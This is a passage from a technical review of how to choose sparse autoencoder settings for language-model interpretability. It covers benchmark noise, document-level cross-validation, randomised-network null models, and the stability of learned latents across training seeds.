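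Their evaluation across several collections of text is more useful for choosing a width, because one can train on one collection and test on another to see whether a wider dictionary still helps. How activations are sampled within a collection also matters. When Ghosh and colleagues chose activations to be as different from one another as possible, instead of at random, reconstruction got worse but automated explanations improved in 79% of comparisons.

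### Tuning to a benchmark

Someone who trains SAEs at 16 settings and keeps the one with the best score will overestimate how good it is, because its high score is partly due to luck. If all 16 are equally good and each score has random error with standard deviation s, the best score is on average about 1.8s too high.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured this error for the *SAEBench* tests by scoring the same Gemma SAE, with about 65,000 latents, five times with different random seeds. He used the spread of the scores to calculate how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable.

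| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated explanations | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a biased classifier and checks whether switching off a few latents removes the bias. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether switching off the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier. Picking the SAE with the highest TPP score from 16 equally good ones would inflate the score by about 0.037, or 40% of the mean score. On RAVEL, BeFOND's lead of 0.079 over BatchTopK at the largest width is much larger than this kind of error.

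Training the SAE again adds more variation. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested widths, each from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions. Four of these measured reconstruction, two were probing tests on the 113 datasets, and one was RAVEL. On many of the others, a different version scored best for each seed, so a choice of widths based on one run of such a test would mostly reflect the seed.

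Some tests can also give worse dictionaries higher scores. With 500 latents switched off, SCR and TPP scores fell during training. On synthetic data with known features, SCR at its usual setting ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Probing tracked true quality much better, but it saturated. With 16 latents, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, even though the average match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

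The remedy, as for any tuned score, is to choose the settings on some tasks, report results on others, and repeat the training with several seeds.

### Cross-validation by document

Cross-validation is a simple alternative to the statistical criteria. It divides the data into parts, trains on all but one, measures the error on the one left out, and repeats this for each part. With billions of tokens, a single held-out set is usually enough.

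Training and held-out data should be split by document rather than by token. Lubana and colleagues found that earlier tokens can explain much of a token's activation, so a random split of tokens puts closely related activations in both sets. Near-duplicate documents should also go in the same set, or a feature that has memorised a boilerplate sentence will appear to generalise. Single-pass training doesn't fully solve this. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby drew batches of 2,048 tokens from about 30,000 stored passages, so when the SAE reached a new token, it had often already trained on others from the same passage.

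Dependence also affects the uncertainty of the result. If documents have n tokens each and the errors of two tokens in a document have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is larger by a factor of

$$1+(n-1)\rho$$

With 1,000-token documents and a correlation of 0.05 between tokens in the same document, a million tokens give about as much information as 20,000 independent ones. To compare two SAEs, one should score both on the same documents and calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole documents.

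In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated a standard search for circuits, treated as sets of connections, on resampled data. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the connections found in either. They tentatively suggest 80% overlap as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Changing the search settings could matter even more. For the task of naming a later year than the one in the prompt, two variants of the search found circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three. The circuits failed to reproduce the model's output about equally often (20% and 19% of the time), so, as with dictionaries of different widths, the usual measure of fit gave no clear basis for choosing between them.

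Even a perfect split leaves a larger problem, because the encoder receives the held-out activation before reconstructing it. In the earlier example of 16,384 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the best 64 atoms use about 350 degrees of freedom on pure noise, so they explain about 46% of the variance of held-out noise. A similar rough calculation gives about 40% for the random atoms of Korznikov and colleagues. Much of their 58% may therefore require no structure in the activations.

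More atoms and more active latents give the encoder more ways to match each new vector, so held-out error usually keeps falling. The gap between training and held-out error is only about 2m/N, so the held-out curve nearly matches the training curve, which has no minimum. Good held-out reconstruction also doesn't imply correct features. In a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 features of widely varying frequency, four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones.

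A fairer held-out test hides part of each activation vector. Art Owen and Patrick Perry proposed a related method for matrix factorisation in 2009. For an SAE, one could estimate the code from half the coordinates, using the corresponding half of each atom, and then predict the other half. On pure noise with k atoms chosen in advance, the error on the hidden half rises by a fraction of about 2k/d, whereas ordinary held-out error falls by k/d. For 100 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the rise is about 8.7% and the fall is 4.3%.

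This score can have a minimum, so it could help choose both sparsity and width. Computing it requires an iterative search for the code, because a trained encoder takes the whole vector as input. Correlated errors would also make the score less reliable, since the visible half would then contain information about the errors in the hidden half.

### Where a null model is necessary

The statistical criteria and the tests on new data detect different problems.

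| Method | Memorised tokens | Structure present without training | Dependence on the text | Tuning to a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood, averaged over codes and dictionary | Yes | No | No | No |
| REML | Partly, for rare latents | No | No | No |
| Effective degrees of freedom | Only if one retrains the SAE | No | No | No |
| AIC and BIC | Weakly | No | No | No |
| Description length, including the dictionary | Yes | No | No | No |
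| New documents from the same source | Yes | No | No | No |
| Text from another source | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Randomised networks | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| New tasks and new training seeds | No | No | No | Yes |

A criterion such as marginal likelihood doesn't use a benchmark, so it avoids tuning to one unless someone chooses the prior by benchmark score. But it measures only how well a dictionary models variation in activations, and the activations of a network with random weights also have structure. No complexity penalty can distinguish structure that training added from structure that came from the input text.

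One could run the whole selection procedure on both the trained network and several randomised copies. If a criterion chose about 50,000 latents for all of them, that width would probably reflect the vocabulary. If the trained network supported a much wider dictionary, the difference would be better evidence of learned structure, although its dictionary might not share most of its atoms with those of the randomised copies.

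*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of the activations as a null model that takes little compute, but they wouldn't test an SAE retrained on the rotated activations, because it could rotate its atoms in the same way and reach the same loss with the same width and sparsity. Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations would test for sparse structure of any origin. Only a network with randomised weights would test whether training produced that structure.

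## How stable the learned latents are, and stability as a selection rule

Two SAE training runs that differ only in their random starting weights learn different dictionaries. A latent that reappears in every run at least doesn't depend on the starting weights, but one found in a single run may be an accident of that run. Comparing runs doesn't require a list of true features, so some researchers propose choosing an SAE's settings by how well repeated runs agree.

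### Matching latents between runs

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so comparing two runs requires matching their latents first. Most studies do this using the cosine similarity between the latents' atoms. One-to-one matching gives every latent a different partner, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest average similarity. Many-to-one matching pairs each latent with the most similar latent in the other run, so several latents can share a partner.

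Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, average the absolute similarity over all one-to-one pairs. Other studies count the latents whose similarity to their partner reaches a threshold, usually 0.7. A threshold of 0.7 allows angles of up to about 45 degrees, but chance matches are still practically impossible in a language model, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04.

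In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measure stability for each latent separately. A latent's reappearance probability is the chance that a new run contains an atom whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7. To estimate this probability, they train N more SAEs with different seeds and calculate the share that contain such an atom. They use many-to-one matching because it needs less computation, and one-to-one matching gave almost the same set of matched latents.

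None of these measures compares an atom with the network's own features. Suppose a feature has direction f, and the matching atoms in two runs each have cosine c with f. Let ρ be the cosine between their errors, meaning the parts of the two atoms perpendicular to f. The similarity between the runs is then

$$c^2 + (1-c^2)\,\rho$$

If the errors are unrelated, ρ is about zero and the two runs' atoms are less similar to each other than to the feature. For example, two atoms that each have c = 0.84 have a similarity of about 0.7. But if both runs make the same error, ρ is 1 and their atoms match perfectly, however far they are from the feature. Comparing seeds can therefore reveal random errors but not systematic ones.

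### How much two runs share

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) drew attention to the problem. Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one MLP block in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order each time. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

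Even with nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each of the other runs, only about 1% would be unmatched, so some latents must be far more reproducible than others. The unmatched latents were harder to explain on average, but many had good explanations. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its assigned partner in another run had a similarity of only 0.10. A single SAE therefore probably misses many latents that a researcher would find useful.

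In the same experiments, the overlap fell as the dictionary widened and as k rose, and grew with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained seven types of SAE on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and three seeds, and reported the most consistent setting for each type. The average similarity between matched latents was 0.82 for TopK, 0.77 for BatchTopK and 0.47 for L1. On Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.79 for TopK and 0.57 for L1. More similar latents also had more similar explanations. When a language model rated how alike the explanations of two matched latents were, from 1 to 10, the least similar pairs averaged 1.7 and the most similar averaged 8.3.

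Rare latents were less stable. In the TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common.

L1 SAEs were the most stable in Paulo and Belrose's tests but the least stable in Song and colleagues' tests. Dead latents may explain the difference. A latent that stops firing early keeps a direction close to its random start, so it has no counterpart in other runs. Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs had many such latents, which lowered their average stability. Stability should therefore be reported both with and without dead latents.

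Agreement between the encoder and decoder directions on a latent's partner is, alone, weak evidence of stability. Ghosh and colleagues matched the BatchTopK latents learned from 5 million tokens to those learned from 500 million. The two directions gave the same partner for 67% of latents, but only 2% were close matches. In an L1 SAE, a latent for medical topics had a partner that was active on mathematical expressions and code. Two of their three example pairs also have the same index number in both dictionaries, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The two SAEs therefore probably started from the same random weights, which may explain some of the agreement.

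### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

The most detailed evidence comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, k = 64 and a billion training tokens. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or very few, and the average reappearance probability was about 0.75.

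They then compared types of SAE at the same layer and width.

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
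| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Every increase in k improved TopK's reconstruction but reduced its stability. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit on active latents leaves fewer equally good solutions for training to reach. The L1 SAEs were by far the most stable but reconstructed much worse at similar L0. JumpReLU offers a better compromise. At an explained variance of 0.902, it had about a third as many unstable latents as TopK, though it used 93 active latents to TopK's 80.

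Longer training doesn't remove all the unstable latents. As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, their share in the main TopK setting fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

Unstable latents matter little for reconstruction. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make the comparison fair. Explained variance and the language model's predictions still got worse by much less than when they switched off the stable latents. Unstable latents also tend to respond to spelling. 39% of their explanations contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents, whose explanations more often mentioned phrases. A latent with a small average effect can still be important, since someone looking for a rare behaviour may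 need one that hardly ever fires.

The results for width are less regular. The table gives the number of stable latents, calculated from the published shares, with the share in brackets.

| Model and layer | Width 16,384 | Width 32,768 | Width 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 7,300 (45%) | 14,400 (44%) | 28,300 (43%) |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 8,400 (51%) | 18,600 (57%) | 20,700 (32%) |
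| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 9,200 (56%) | 18,000 (55%) | 31,600 (48%) |

The share of GPT-2 latents that are stable at the smallest width is lower here than the 52% in the previous table, possibly because the number of runs differed. On GPT-2, this share hardly changes with width, and the number of stable latents almost doubles with each doubling of width, so neither gives a reason to stop widening the dictionary. On Pythia-160M, the number of stable latents nearly levels off at the last doubling, and 47% of the latents in the widest dictionary are unstable. Counting stable latents may therefore suggest a width for some models, but it does not for GPT-2 at the widths tested.

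### Latents that vary within a shared subspace

When a latent fails to reappear, the new run may still represent the same part of the activation space using different axes. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues collected the unstable atoms of each run. Let P_A project onto the r main directions of the unstable atoms in run A, and let X_B contain the unstable atoms of run B. The share of run B's atoms that those directions capture is

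$$\frac{\|P_A X_B\|_F^2}{\|X_B\|_F^2}$$

This share was nearly as high as when the r directions came from run B itself. The unstable atoms also spread over fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank, a count of dimensions that gives less weight to the weaker ones, was 59–65% of the full 768, compared with about 81% for equally large sets of stable atoms.

Gerasimov and colleagues generated synthetic activations in 32 dimensions from 80 features in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. All the runs represented roughly the same plane but divided it among their latents differently.

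The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the word "subspace" may suggest. An effective rank of 65% is about 500 dimensions, and a subspace that large would capture about 65% of the squared length of a random direction on average. Agreement between subspaces is meaningful only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline of r/d, where r is the dimension of the subspace and d is the dimension of the full space. Gerasimov and colleagues treat the shared subspace as one possible mechanism and don't claim that it explains every unstable latent.

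### Stability on a random network

When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the analysis on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving most unstable. Many latents still received good automated explanations, as in the earlier work on random networks, so measuring stability revealed a difference between the trained and random models that was not apparent from the explanations.

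The random network may still have reproducible structure despite the collapse. Its activations probably depend mostly on the current token and its position, so each token may need far fewer than 64 latents. If so, forcing 64 to be active would make most of them fit whatever remains, and they would fit it differently in each run. The dictionary may also be too narrow, since the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, about three times the number of latents. Training on the random network with a smaller k and a wider dictionary would show whether the instability comes from the network or from unsuitable settings.

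### Predicting stability from one run

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single run which latents are stable. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m, using three seeds, and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. This standard is looser than one based on 96 runs, since a latent that reappears with probability 0.8 would pass 64% of the time.

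Lim and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to six properties of each latent, such as how often it is active and how much the reconstruction error rises without it. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the regression scored the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% using activation frequency alone. The best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a latent's atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, although they had expected crowding to make it easier for training to arrive at different directions.

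The matches seem genuine, and not just a result of crowded latents having some atom nearby. Matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation for the second-best match was at most 0.03.

A model fitted on Pythia-70m worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, it ranked 77% of pairs correctly once Lim and colleagues had rescaled the six properties to GPT-2's own averages and spreads, but only 41% without rescaling, which is worse than guessing. A model fitted after 50 million training tokens and applied after a billion ranked 70% of pairs correctly. The method ranks latents within a dictionary, so it can help someone decide which latents of a finished SAE to trust, but it doesn't estimate how stable one dictionary is compared with another.

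The same study reports the largest effect of k. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3.4% at k = 256. At k = 256, 69% of latents were dead, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable. Pythia-70m's activations have 512 dimensions, so k = 256 is half the activation dimension. An L0 of 200 on Gemma-2-2B would be about 9% of the activation dimension, so the collapse is weak evidence about that setting.

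### Shrinking the dictionary with a weight penalty

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to make latents more stable by adding a penalty on the SAE's weights to the loss:

$$\lambda_w\left(\|W_{enc}\|_F^2 + \|W_{dec}\|_F^2\right)$$

Because the atoms are held at length 1, the decoder's part of the penalty is constant and only the encoder weights shrink. On Pythia-70M, under 2% of active latents passed a strict test of matching across three seeds without the penalty, and about 35% passed with it.

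The penalty also killed most of the latents, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 at k = 40. In absolute numbers, shared latents therefore increased from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly selects a smaller dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents might learn similar ones. They did not train one, so that is the obvious next experiment. If they are right, the penalty would be a way to choose the width during training, though someone would still have to choose λ_w.

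The surviving latents were better for steering, which means adding an atom to the activations to change the model's output. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. But the success rate counts only latents with a valid explanation, and 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised SAE had none. Counting those 115 as failures lowers the 13.0% to 8.0%.

These figures also show how much stability depends on the details of training. Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of latents had a match in another run by decoder direction alone. Lim and colleagues studied the same layer of the same model and found that 64% of latents matched in both other runs at k = 64. The two studies used different training procedures and widths that differed by a factor of two, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. Comparing widths or sparsity levels requires keeping the rest of the procedure fixed.

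### What stability selection guarantees

Statisticians have a formal method for using stability to select variables. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, designed it for problems such as the lasso, where the usual ways of choosing the penalty tend to include too many irrelevant predictors. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random half of the data.
2. Run the lasso on it over a range of penalties, and record which variables it selects at each.
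3. Repeat this many times.
4. Keep every variable whose selection frequency reaches a threshold π at one or more of the penalties.

If there are p candidate variables and each half of the data leads to q selections on average, the expected number of false selections V satisfies

$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

With 1,000 candidates, 20 selections and a threshold π of 0.9, the bound on the expected number of false selections is 0.5. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) repeats the original advice to set π between 0.6 and 0.9, where the exact value should have little influence.

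Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the method on 115 samples of a bacterium, each with measurements of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so the 4,082 shuffled genes could not predict anything. The lasso with a penalty chosen by cross-validation still selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by selection frequency, four of the six unshuffled genes came first, and all six did after they added more randomness to the lasso.

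The bound assumes that the original method is no worse than guessing and that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable, so each is equally likely to be selected. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, drop both assumptions, as *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes. They split the data into pairs of complementary halves and bound the number of selected variables that have a low probability of selection, without defining which variables are irrelevant.

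An SAE fits this framework poorly because each run learns its own directions instead of selecting from a fixed list of candidates, so p is undefined. The bound would also be useless for any modest value of p. With 16,384 latents per run and a threshold of 0.95, guaranteeing that at most 1% of them are false would require about 1.8 million exchangeable candidates. Shah and Samworth's version avoids the exchangeability assumption, but applied to latents it would guarantee only that the selected latents tend to reappear.

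Another problem with the SAE studies is that they vary the random seed, whereas stability selection varies the data. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained every run on the same data in the same order. Principal component analysis shows that directions can be stable across seeds without carrying over well to new data. It has no random start, so its directions are perfectly stable across seeds, but Peng and colleagues found that they carry over from one collection of text to another far less often than SAE atoms do. A better test would train each pair of SAEs on separate halves of the documents.

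### Choosing the rank of a matrix factorisation

Choosing an SAE's width resembles choosing the rank of a matrix factorisation, which is the number of components used to approximate a table of data. In 2004, Jean-Philippe Brunet and colleagues proposed a stability rule for non-negative factorisation of gene data. For each rank, they ran the algorithm from many random starts and recorded how often each pair of samples fell into the same group. They recommended the rank at which the groupings start to become less consistent across runs. In 2016, Siqi Wu and colleagues compared the learned dictionaries directly, much as SAE researchers do, and chose 21 patterns for images of gene expression in fruit-fly embryos.

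Theory gives a reason to be cautious about using stability to select a model. Shai Ben-David, Ulrike von Luxburg and Dávid Pál showed in 2006 that, with enough data, a clustering method that minimises an objective function is stable whenever the best solution is unique, even if the number of clusters is wrong. For example, if two of three groups lie close together, a method set to find two clusters will merge those two every time.

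Synthetic tests of SAEs are more encouraging about choosing width by stability. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data from 80 features. The average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77, because several latents could match each feature and different runs learned different ones. So stability fell when the dictionary was too wide, even though it contained all the features. With 80 latents for 800 features, the similarity between runs was lower still, at about 0.62. The similarity to the true features was 0.74, only slightly better than the 0.68 or so that randomly chosen atoms would score with 800 features in 20 dimensions.

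### Reproducible mistakes

Choosing k by stability usually means choosing the smallest value tested. On GPT-2, the unstable share of TopK latents more than doubled between k = 32 and k = 80. Song and colleagues tried six values from 20 to 640 on Pythia-160M, and 20 was the most consistent. Probing results on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1b were best at an L0 near 200. So far, stability favors sparser SAEs than probing does, but no study has measured both on the same SAEs over a wide range of k.

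Stability is least informative when L0 is too low. Mixing correlated features then lowers the error, so separate runs should tend to make the same mistake. In the earlier example of one latent for two correlated features, the best atom is tilted 32 degrees away from the more common feature. Two well-trained runs would both find this atom, so their latents would have a similarity of 1 with each other but only 0.85 with that feature.

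This pattern isn't universal. On Gemma-2-2B, Song and colleagues found TopK most consistent at k = 80, and less consistent at 20 and 40. Stability can therefore fall when k is too small, although 80 is still less than half the L0 that the probing tests favour. For JumpReLU on GPT-2, the share of unstable latents was lowest at the middle of the three sparsities.

Song and colleagues also argue from synthetic data that stability should peak at the true sparsity. They generated data with 8 of 40 features active at a time and found that recovery of the features was best at k = 8, falling faster below that value than above it. They therefore recommend setting k slightly too high when in doubt. But the data had only 8 dimensions, so any 8 linearly independent atoms could reconstruct every sample exactly, and the true code was not the only one that used just 8 atoms. Their plot also shows similarity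 to the true features, not similarity between runs. Repeating the test in a space with many more dimensions and plotting both kinds of similarity would be easy and would show directly whether agreement between runs peaks at the true sparsity.

### Ways to use stability despite this

One option is to combine stability with reconstruction. Song and colleagues suggest that k is probably too high if reconstruction is good but the runs disagree, and too low if the runs agree but reconstruction is poor. Using both measures avoids automatically choosing the smallest k, but someone has to decide how much reconstruction error is acceptable, as when comparing SAEs by description length.

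A stability test can also compare runs that differ in more than the seed. The amount of feature mixing in the latents depends on L0, so a latent that keeps the same direction at an L0 of 50 and of 200 is less likely to be an artefact of either setting. The cosine similarity threshold would have to be well above 0.7, because a latent tilted by 32 degrees still scores about 0.85. The test would still miss some errors, such as a latent that merges two features that always occur together.

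Matching subspaces instead of single atoms would avoid penalising an SAE for dividing a plane or larger subspace differently in each training run. A group of latents could then count as stable even if none of its members is, but researchers would have to interpret the group as a whole, since its individual latents have no special meaning. The measure would also have to subtract the agreement expected by chance, or large groups would always look stable.

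Gerasimov and colleagues pool latents from several runs instead of relying on one. They add each atom to the pool unless its cosine similarity with an atom already there is 0.7 or more. They then initialize a new SAE with the 16,384 pooled atoms that have the highest reappearance probabilities and train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. Its explained variance nearly matched that of an ordinary SAE, and far fewer of its latents were unstable. An SAE initialized with the least reproducible atoms did worse than a randomly initialized one given the same brief training.

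On *SAEBench*, the pooled SAE scored slightly higher than the ordinary one on probing (0.673 against 0.656) and automated explanations (0.850 against 0.818). It scored slightly lower on two tests that switch latents off, but by less than the smallest differences Chanin found reliable for those tests on a Gemma SAE.

Pooling can make an SAE more stable without making its reconstruction much worse, but it requires training several SAEs first. Four source runs were enough to fill the new dictionary mostly with reproducible atoms. During the brief training, however, some of the atoms drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. Pooling also can't correct a systematic error, because an atom that is wrong in the same way in every run gets the highest reappearance probability and enters the new dictionary first. In these experiments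 the user still fixed both the width and k. One could instead let the pool determine the width by keeping every atom above a chosen reappearance probability, but on GPT-2 the number of such atoms would probably keep growing with the width of the source SAEs.
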